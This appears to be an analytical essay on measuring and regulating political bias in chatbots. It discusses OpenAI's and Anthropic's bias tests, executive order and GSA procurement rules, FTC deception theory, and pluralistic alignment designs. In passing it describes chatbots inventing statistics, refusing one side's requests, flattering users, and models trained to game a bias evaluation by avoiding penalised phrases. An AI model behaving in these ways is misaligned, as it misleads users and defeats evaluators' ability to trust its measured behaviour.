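Suppose people ask four chatbots about laws that require voters to show photo ID. Supporters say these laws prevent fraud, and opponents say they stop eligible people from voting.

| What the chatbot does | Accurate? | Treats mirrored requests alike? | Seems balanced? | Takes no side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Summarises the research correctly, including that impersonation at polling stations is very rare | Yes | Yes | Not to everyone | Yes |
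| B: Writes equally good essays for and against on request, with an invented statistic in each | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: Writes an accurate essay against the laws but declines to write one in favour | Yes | No | No | Yes, in that it never gives an opinion |
| D: Sets out both cases fairly, then recommends rejecting the laws | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |

Chatbot A is a problem for anyone who measures neutrality by asking readers. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that some studies have found that models focused on accuracy can look biased when the facts favour one side. A fifth chatbot that refused every question about voter ID would take no side and treat everyone alike, but it would be useless to a voter who wanted to understand the debate.

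### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) defines political bias and describes a test based on that definition. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, drawn from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal prompt includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

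OpenAI used its model GPT-5 thinking to score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grader looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist
- declining a political question without a valid reason

The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

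The models showed little or no bias on calm prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative ones. This could reflect a slant in the models or a difference between the prompts, since OpenAI gives no evidence that its liberal and conservative versions are equally provocative.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The rate could be much higher among political responses, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that 10 percent of political responses were biased. If one in 100 were, the share would be 1 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions,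 but it does not report the rate for political questions alone.

The five faults don't include inaccuracy, so Chatbot B, whose invented statistics help both sides equally, could do well on this test. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search, and its detailed testing covered only US English.

### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Anthropic published a different test a month later, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides and compares the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic* quotes one pair, which asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then that the law weakens it. A model that writes three solid paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other does badly. The test also records whether the model acknowledges opposing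 perspectives and how often it refuses. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* reports that the test contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

Axios reported these scores for even-handedness:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

If each score is the share of pairs a model passed, chance alone could move a score of 95 percent by about 1.2 points either way. The margin is wider if pairs on the same topic tend to pass or fail together. The top four models are therefore nearly tied, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 are clearly behind.

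The paired test is a large improvement on the method of Missouri's attorney general, who relied on one answer from each chatbot. But the pairs concern US politics, and each conversation has only one turn, so a chatbot that starts out even-handed and drifts towards the user's opinion over an hour would pass. The test also rewards symmetry where the evidence is lopsided. A model that wrote an equally persuasive case for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would score as even-handed despite being inaccurate.

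Anthropic acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition or method of measurement. It released the test under an open-source licence, so a regulator or competitor can repeat it.

### Slant as readers see it

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by asking the public to judge it. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs without seeing the models' names. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) draws on 180,126 of these evaluations.

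Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Participants rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Gemini also came first in Anthropic's test, although the two projects may have used different versions.

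The agreement between the parties makes it hard to dismiss the result as Republican grievance, but it does not establish that the answers were wrong. Readers can see that an answer supports one side's policy, but they may not know whether it left out an important study. They also compare the answer with the centre of American opinion in 2025, so the same answer might seem conservative in Sweden.

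The most useful finding for consumer law came from an experiment in which the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. With that instruction, people perceived less slant, particularly Republicans, and reported being more satisfied. This is some evidence that neutrality matters to customers, and Missouri lacked such evidence. However, greater satisfaction in a survey doesn't show that people would choose or pay for a different chatbot.

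The experiment also shows how much a system prompt can change the result. A researcher who tests a model without the instructions its developer adds to the finished product may be measuring a version that customers never use.

### Prompts, graders and developers

OpenAI's results depend heavily on its choice of prompts. Suppose a model scores 0.02 on calm prompts and 0.20 on charged ones. Its average is 0.092 if two in five prompts are charged, as in OpenAI's test, but 0.056 if only one in five is. The second average is 39 percent lower, a larger improvement than OpenAI reported for GPT-5, even though the model hasn't changed.

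OpenAI's grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models being graded. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of slant when writing, it may also overlook it when grading. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers, but those also came from OpenAI.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, January 2026), the most recent of these measurements, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified "Far Left" content 19.2 percent of the time and "Far Right" content only 2.0 percent of the time. This gives more reason for caution, because a grader that makes these errors would exaggerate how far left a chatbot leans and miss much of the slant on the far right.

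Graders do not always err in that direction, and the models that Ceron and colleagues used to label training documents erred in the opposite one. Classifying an article is also a different task from marking an answer against detailed instructions. Before relying on a grader, an investigator would need to have people with different political views check a sample of its marks.

Sakhawat and colleagues also found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models with downloadable weights. They concluded that a single left-right score is not enough, since a model can lean one way on culture and another on economics. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the scores describe the models of 2025 better than those customers use now.

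Developers also have a commercial interest in the results of their own tests. Two points count slightly in favour of Anthropic's test: its own models did not come first, and outsiders can repeat it. OpenAI's post includes only sample prompts and simplified grader instructions, too little for outsiders to reproduce its scores. OpenAI also says it built the evaluation to train its models as well as test them. Such training can improve a model, or it can teach the model to avoid the phrases that lose marks.

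### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be completely neutral, but that developers can approximate neutrality and usually should try. They make several arguments for the first part:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance.
- No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderates hold political positions too.
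- Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can be certain of an action's consequences or of a decision-maker's true intent, so nobody can verify neutrality in either sense.
- Models learn from biased data and biased human feedback. They also answer partly at random, so even a model that is neutral on average can give a biased answer.

They then describe eight approximations. In their notation, *M*(*x*) is a model's answer to the prompt *x*.

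| Approximation | What happens | Formal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines | *M*(*x*) is empty |
| Avoidance | The model gives a related answer that sidesteps the question | *M*(*x*) is more than a distance *k* from the answer the user wanted |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | *M*(*x*) contains views *y*₁ to *y*ₘ |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | *M*(*x*) pairs a view *y*ᵢ with a description of its bias |
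| Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets much the same answer | *M*(*x*) is about the same for any two sets of user data |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a model that shares their leaning | A user with bias *j* gets model *M*ⱼ |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | Model *M*ᵢ comes with a description of its bias |
| Neutrality through diversity | The market offers models with different leanings | The variance of the models' answers exceeds *k* |

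Uniform and reflective neutrality are close to opposites. Two companies could both call their chatbots neutral, one because its chatbot tells everyone the same thing and the other because its chatbot agrees with each customer. In their letter on sycophancy, 42 attorneys general complained about the second kind of behavior.

The arguments that neutrality is impossible are strong against a promise to have no political bias, but weaker against narrower claims. A test of mirrored requests needs no neutral midpoint, because it compares two answers with each other. Silence may help the stronger side in an election, but a customer who reads that a chatbot "does not favour either party" is probably thinking about its answers, not about who wins. Investigators routinely infer intent from documents, and a system prompt that instructs a model to praise one party is good evidence of intent. Randomness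 in a model's answers only means that a company shouldState its promise as a rate, as manufacturers do with defects.

Fisher and colleagues accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible among people who agree on values such as tolerance. Their experiment supports their position better than the philosophical argument does. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3 several kinds of questions and compared the answers with the kind they thought appropriate. When the questions asked for political opinions, they wanted the models to present several views. GPT-4o did so 99.3 percent of the time, while R1 took a side in about 21 percent of its answers.

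The researchers also wrote 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for which they wanted a direct answer with no balancing of viewpoints. GPT-4o gave a direct answer 64.6 percent of the time, while Claude presented several views 68.8 percent of the time, which counted against it. But the declaration includes a right to medical care, and Americans disagree about whether government should guarantee that. The researchers had to decide which questions were open to debate before they could measure neutrality. They describe their choices as subjective, and a conservative lawyer would choose differently from a progressive one.

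The grading was also imprecise. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and human annotators agreed with its labels in 75 percent of the cases they checked, so small differences between models mean little.

Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" instead of a pass mark. It would report a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy. This would fit the FTC's view that disclosure can prevent deception. Someone would still have to choose the questions used to produce each number, and the researchers leave open whether that should be governments, companies or users.

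### The federal government's definition

The US government has had to define neutrality for its own purchases. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy.

Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not slant their answers to serve "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

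The first principle concerns accuracy, and the second mostly concerns the developer's intent, so a slant the model picked up by accident might not violate the second. The exception for judgements that users can see resembles the FTC's later position that a company may steer its model if it tells people that it does so.

The order is not politically neutral. Axios observed that it defines bias partly by the government's own positions on contested subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). A model that volunteered praise for DEI programmes would be a more obvious target than one that volunteered criticism of them.

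Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025 to tell agencies how to apply the principles. Agencies must update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 and put the principles into new contracts. They must also ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

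An agency that needs more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and the vendor's own bias tests, including those that use pairs of political prompts. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include the EU, China and Colorado. Agencies should make the requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

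Vought did not define "ideological dogma" or say how much difference between paired answers is acceptable. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall complained that the administration had offered no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias, or avoid sliding into censorship. The suggestion to use paired prompts only partly addresses his complaint.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) went further than the order. It contains a contract clause under which an AI system, by default, "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." This is a standard for results, so a contractor could breach it without intending any slant. The administration chose a kind of test for political viewpoints that its FTC rejected for race and sex three months later.

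Contractors must test for bias, fix, at their own expense, any material bias the government identifies, and verify every year that they still comply. If they fail to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment. The clause gives no numerical threshold. Its two principles can also conflict, since an accurate answer about vaccines and autism disadvantages a viewpoint.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, changed its mind twice.

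| Version | What the contractor must do | How it treats ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Names DEI as an example of a dogma |
| June 2026 draft | Ensure that the model follows them | Bans manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma", without an example |
| October 2026 clause | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model respond factually, with priority for accuracy and objectivity | Mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgements |

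The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let the agency test models with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret. A contractor could fail a neutrality test without learning the questions. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that under the June version, GSA would have had to reveal its benchmarks only if it took action against a contractor over bias.

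Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that seriously objected to the June draft of the GSA's AI contract clause, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Commenters complained about, among other things, the "unbiased AI principles". The final wording still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using a model at any time, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

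GSA's retreat suggests that even a buyer with great bargaining power found it easier to ask contractors for effort and accuracy than to make them guarantee ideological neutrality. A buyer can also manage with a vague standard, which a regulator cannot do. GSA can stop using a model if it dislikes the answers, but the FTC would have to convince a court that a company had misled its customers.

### Which claims a regulator could check

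A regulator could check a claim that names the test and the result. One example is "Our model treated both sides alike in 95 percent of Anthropic's published pairs", because anyone can rerun the test. Another is "In a survey of 10,000 Americans, most people rated our answers neutral", if the company kept the data. The regulator would not have to agree that either test is the right measure of neutrality. The company might still mislead people if it advertised a good score and hid a bad one.

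OpenAI's estimate of 0.01 percent is also a factual claim, but outsiders cannot check it without access to private conversations and the full grading instructions. The FTC could demand both. The same post's opening statement that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" describes a goal, so evidence of bias would not make it false.

No regulator could confirm the claim "Our chatbot is politically neutral", because no test covers all four meanings, but a regulator could sometimes disprove it. Chatbot C, for example, helps one side and turns the other away, which is not neutral in any ordinary sense. A regulator could establish this pattern with a few hundred mirrored requests, without knowing the right answer about voter ID.

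The difficult cases fall in between, such as a chatbot whose answers are accurate but seem left-leaning to most readers. If the FTC followed Ferguson's reasoning in IntelliVision, the company would need evidence for every reasonable reading of "neutral", including perceived balance, and could lose even though every answer was true. If the company then softened accurate statements until readers saw them as balanced, it would produce the "worse output" that the FTC condemns in its steering proposal. A company can avoid this problem by advertising the accuracy of its answers and publishing its results on perceived slant separately.

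Any of these claims can also go out of date. A developer may change its model or system prompt several times a year, so a score from May could be wrong by October. GSA's clause requires contractors to report, within seven days, a change that materially increases bias. Consumers get no such notice, so a regulator would have to test the version that was on sale when the company made the claim.

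## What these rules mean for pluralistic alignment

People understand "neutral" in different ways, so a developer may do better to design a model for customers who disagree than to promise that it takes no side. Researchers call the first approach pluralistic alignment. Standard training on feedback works against it by fitting the model to average preferences and treating disagreement as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three alternative designs, and consumer law affects each differently.

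### Three designs

Suppose 60 percent of a country's adults think doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die, and 40 percent disagree. A user asks a chatbot whether the law should permit it.

| Design | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable view | "Supporters say patients should control how they die. Opponents say doctors should never end a life, and that frail patients may feel pressured." |
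| Steerable | Adopts the perspective the user picks | For a user who picked Catholic teaching: "No, because deliberately ending an innocent life is always wrong." |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population does | "Yes" in about 60 conversations out of 100, "No" in about 40 |

The Overton design is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. If *W*(*x*) is the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, a model *M* is Overton-pluralistic when *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*). The 60 to 40 split makes no difference, because both groups are large enough for their answers to count as reasonable.

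A steerable model takes a second input, *a*, which might be a religion, a culture or a school of philosophy. Its answer *M*(*x*, *a*) must faithfully reflect *a*. A distributional model instead has to match a chosen population *G*. For every possible answer *y*:

P(*M* answers *y* to *x*) = P(a member of *G* answers *y* to *x*)

Developers can combine these designs. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without taking a stance. It also told them to cover each significant view on a topic in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This is roughly an Overton answer with some weighting by popularity. Users can also ask for an argument from one side, which makes the model partly steerable.

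### How well the designs work

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that chatbots already give partly Overton-style answers, since long replies tend to include a few perspectives. GPT-4o presented several views on nearly every political question that Fisher and colleagues asked. But such answers may still leave out reasonable views. To measure coverage, researchers need a list of views that a model ought to include, and the benchmark OvertonBench bases its list on people's judgements. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the choice of people determines whose Overton window the benchmark measures.

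An earlier system produced Overton-style answers by having separate models represent different communities and another model summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler method that trains a single small model to produce these answers.

The evidence on steerable models is mixed. Liu and colleagues could override most answers in models that were neutral after training, but almost none in models that leaned Republican after training. Offering users a choice of perspectives may therefore have little effect if the developer has already trained a strong lean into the model.

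A model can also give the expected answer for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models applied the decision policies of particular organisations. In one field, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well their reasoning followed the policy. A customer who checked only the final answers could miss faulty reasoning until an unusual case came up.

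Distributional models are the hardest to get right, partly because a model can describe a population's opinions accurately without answering in proportion to them. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) distinguishes the split of opinion a model reports when asked from the probabilities it assigns to its own answers. Earlier research found that the reported split was usually closer to real opinion, while the probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. In the assisted dying example, a model might correctly report that 60 percent of people say "Yes" but answer "Yes" itself 95 percent of the time.

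Researchers score a model by comparing its distribution of answers with survey results. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, weights each respondent's choice by demographic group and compares the totals with the model's probabilities. However, a model can score well by accident. *Speak vs. Know* compared opinion in 66 countries and regions with the split that one model, OLMo 3.1, reported when it was not asked to represent any country. Mongolia was the second-closest match, which the paper attributes to Mongolian opinion being spread almost evenly across the options. Similarly, a model that had no information about a population and split its answers 50 to 50 would be only 10 points off if the population split 60 to 40, but 40 points off if it split 90 to 10.

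Training can improve how well models match opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found that trained models could also match opinion, though imperfectly, on new questions from the same field. But models trained on data from *Family Feud*, a television quiz in which contestants guess popular survey answers, lost some of their creative ability.

### The assisted dying answers under three legal systems

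| Design | US deception law | EU law | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Low risk, unless the company promised to include every view | Low risk | Lawful if every view it presents is permitted |
| Steerable | Low risk if the user chose the perspective | Some risk before a vote or with vulnerable users | Lawful for permitted perspectives |
| Distributional | High risk if customers don't know that answers vary by chance | Some risk before a vote | Unlawful where part of the population holds a banned view |

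In the United States, all three answers are opinions that the First Amendment would probably protect, so a deception case would have to be about what the company told customers about its chatbot. A company with an Overton model could face such a case if it advertised "every side of every question", because it would need evidence that it had left nothing out.

A steerable model is the most compatible with the FTC's theory, because the agency objects to objectives that users neither set nor expect, and here the user has set one. That changes if someone else picks the perspective. OpenAI gives the example of a business that instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks the chatbot for its opinion gets a firm "No" and may never learn about the instruction. OpenAI generally allows this, although its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception.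 If the business had advertised impartial answers, the FTC would have a good case against it.

The distributional model is the most likely to mislead an ordinary customer. A woman who asks about assisted dying and is told "No" will probably assume that the chatbot weighed the arguments, when it made a weighted random choice and might have told her neighbour "Yes". If she relies on such answers, she would want to know that. The same model could be sold honestly to a polling company, which can test a claim like "Matches national opinion to within three points" against a survey.

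In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers how a company describes its chatbot but mostly not the chatbot's moral opinions. The Digital Services Act could matter more if it applied to the chatbot. Before a referendum on assisted dying, for example, the developer would then have to consider the chatbot's effect on civic discourse. An Overton answer would be the easiest to defend. A distributional model would recommend one side or the other to millions of voters at random, and a steerable model might give voters only the arguments they already liked, although they would have chosen to receive them.

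None of the three answers would break the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, because none uses a manipulative technique. A companion chatbot might break the ban if it used a seriously ill user's chosen philosophy to pressure him into dying.

Chinese rules probably leave room for all three answers, as long as they do not encourage suicide. But if the user asked whether China should allow opposition parties, an Overton model could present only the views the authorities permit, and a steerable one could not offer a dissident's perspective. If 40 percent of the population wanted opposition parties, 40 percent of a distributional model's answers would favor them, and the authorities would probably treat each of those answers as a violation. The model could still pass the standard's 90 percent test, which averages over many subjects.

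### Choices the law does not settle

Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable views by polling people and setting a minimum level of support. Suppose 8 percent of adults think doctors should help any adult to die on request, whether ill or not. A 5 percent threshold would include this view and a 10 percent threshold would exclude it. Neither threshold makes the model's answer false, so deception law gives no reason to prefer one. The researchers also warn of false balance and suggest stating how much support each view has. Stating support works for moral questions, but on a factual question it would make a popular mistake look stronger than it is.

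The developer of a distributional model has to choose which population to match. The country in the example splits 60 to 40, but the chatbot's users might be younger and split 70 to 30. A model that matched the EU as a whole could contradict the majority in some member states. The model would also repeat cruel or dangerous opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer decided which opinions were unreasonable and filtered them out.

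Steerable models need a default for people who never open the settings. OpenAI's default is objectivity, which Anthropic or xAI might define differently. The FTC's theory applies most directly to this default, because users who haven't chosen a setting have only their expectations, and the agency has to infer them.

### Published specifications as promises

A developer could explain its choices in a model specification, but it might then be held legally responsible for what it wrote. The closest precedent is the privacy policy. No general federal law requires American companies to publish one, but the FTC has treated statements in privacy policies as representations to consumers since the late 1990s. The online shop Toysmart promised never to share its customers' information with third parties, then offered its customer list for sale when it failed in 2000. The FTC sued it for deception.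 In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had, among other things, let apps see information users had restricted to their friends, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

These cases have gone ahead even though few people read privacy policies, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material. Courts have seldom tested this approach because most of the companies settled.

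Model specifications are only partly comparable to privacy policies, because a privacy policy mostly describes what a company does, while a specification mostly describes how the company hopes its model will behave. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the October 2026 version repeats that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

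*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under that version, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. If ChatGPT volunteered that assisted dying should be legal, it would miss this target, but OpenAI would not have deceived anyone, because it had said that its models fall short. The company would be in more trouble if it knew that ChatGPT routinely took one side but told customers otherwise.

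The Spec also commits OpenAI itself to being transparent with people who use products such as ChatGPT. This covers the important rules behind the model's behaviour and any significant changes OpenAI makes to that behaviour, for example through system messages or because of local laws. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 text with the previous version and found the section containing this commitment unchanged.

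Suppose OpenAI secretly agreed with a foreign government to stop ChatGPT from discussing assisted dying. Investigators could prove the breach from the company's records. Someone who used ChatGPT to think about a dying parent's care would have good reason to mind. The FTC could therefore make a strong case that the promise was false and material.

OpenAI might reply that the Model Spec is a contribution to public debate, not advertising. A similar argument failed in 2002, when the California Supreme Court held in *Kasky v. Nike* that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding that question. OpenAI names users among the Spec's intended readers, which would help the FTC counter this argument.

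Anthropic made a broader statement when it announced the current constitution for its model Claude, calling it the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave and saying that any other training or instruction should be "consistent with both its letter and its underlying spirit". If Anthropic secretly trained Claude to play down criticism of a large customer, that would be hard to reconcile with the constitution's standard of honesty, and the training data would be evidence. But the company could dispute what the "spirit" of a long philosophical document requires, and saying that training "should be" consistent with the constitution is not quite asserting that it always is.

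Anthropic also said it would keep being open about how Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in system cards, its published reports on its models. The FTC would have a clearer case if Anthropic's own tests found a marked political slant and it deliberately left the result out. The agency could cite Anthropic's explanation that publishing the constitution helps people "make informed choices" to show that the promise was material. An isolated bad answer would prove little, because Anthropic warned in the announcement that Claude may not always live up to the document.

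Isolated breaches are common. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 20 test prompts for each statement in documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each developer's own models judged the answers. Anthropic's models complied 81.6 percent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 percent and Google's 64 percent.

These figures would give a state attorney general only weak evidence of deception. The researchers selected prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so the failure rates do not describe ordinary use. They also tested models that are now old, and Google's document was a set of rules for a 2022 research chatbot called Sparrow. Some failures arguably resulted from how the rules were worded. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR.

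### Why a developer might write less

Ahmed and colleagues tested models from six developers, but only three had published a document that the researchers considered a specification. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no such document for their models to violate. If officials treat every detailed rule as a promise, a developer can reduce its risk by publishing only "We aim to be helpful and fair."

OpenAI wants its rules to be precise enough that one reader could write an answer that another would recognise as clearly following or breaking them. That precision helps engineers, but it also makes a breach easy to prove.

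Both leading specifications have recently become more general in some respects. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules in October 2026. Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with longer explanations, while accepting that specific rules can make a model "more predictable, transparent, and testable". Both companies say that capable models need to use judgement in new situations, and there is no sign that lawyers drove the changes. OpenAI also added detailed guidance on memory and human oversight, which it is unlikely to have done if its main aim were to promise less.

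There are good reasons to keep the detail. OpenAI argues that publishing how a model should behave lets people tell whether odd behaviour is intended or a bug. When an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April 2025, outsiders could point out that this went against the Model Spec's guidance against flattery, instead of arguing about taste. A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients needs to know whether the chatbot will take sides on assisted dying, and researchers need a written standard to audit models against.

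Vagueness also carries some legal risk. The FTC inferred a promise of the best possible output from phrases such as "thinking partner", and a company that has published nothing more specific has less to cite in its defence. But a detailed specification may not help much, since the agency wants disclosures to be as prominent as the claims they correct. If few customers read the specification, a developer could be held to it as a promise but be unable to rely on it as a disclosure.

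Officials could reduce this problem by treating a company's stated targets for its model's behaviour as goals rather than promises, and by bringing deception cases only when the company makes false statements about its own conduct or conceals failures it knows about. Legislators could also require every large developer to publish a specification, so that developers would no longer benefit from staying silent. The First Amendment would make it harder for legislators to dictate what the specification says about contested values.

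### What developers are likely to build

One prediction is that legal pressure will push every chatbot towards the same bland answers. There is some evidence of convergence. In Anthropic's test of mirrored requests, the top four models scored within three points of each other, though GPT-5 and Llama 4 were further behind. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic uses system prompts and training rewards to encourage answers it considers neutral, and interprets this as a response to political demands in the US.

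However, even-handed answers need not be bland, since a model can do well on Anthropic's test by writing a forceful essay for each side. The Model Spec of October 2025 discouraged refusals, calling a refusal to discuss a polarising subject "itself a form of agenda". Refusing also did not protect Microsoft from Missouri's attorney general. Chatbots are so far converging on balanced defaults, and there is little evidence that this has made them less willing to discuss moral questions.

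Another possibility is a market of openly partisan models. American law allows it, and a company could answer most deception claims by labeling its model clearly. The technology exists too, since Liu and colleagues produced nearly uniform Democratic or Republican answers by changing the training mixture. But in the slogans that the FTC collected, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI promise expertise and truth rather than loyalty to a party. In the experiment by Westwood and colleagues, people were more satisfied with models instructed to be neutral. A company that wants federal contracts also has a reason to avoid an openly partisan product. Partisan chatbots may well find loyal customers, as partisan news channels have, but they seem more likely to be a niche than the main market.

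User-controlled settings have the best support. They let a company sell one product to people who disagree, and they fit the FTC's theory because the user sets the objective. OpenAI is already moving this way. Constantin reports that most rules in the October 2026 Model Spec remain defaults that users and developers can change. Some legal risk would remain, because the attorneys general who complained about sycophancy could object to a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions at the user's request. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. For example, a "Catholic" setting might fail to represent the many Catholics who support assisted dying.

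The harder cases will involve preferences a chatbot infers. Suppose it remembers that a user goes to Mass, and it starts leaving out the arguments for assisted dying. The user never asked for that, and it could be the kind of hidden objective the FTC describes. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that OpenAI's revised Spec tells models to distinguish what users said from what the model inferred, and to answer fully and accurately when asked how they used personal context. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. An investigator could test whether personalisation changed an answer by asking the same question from a new account.
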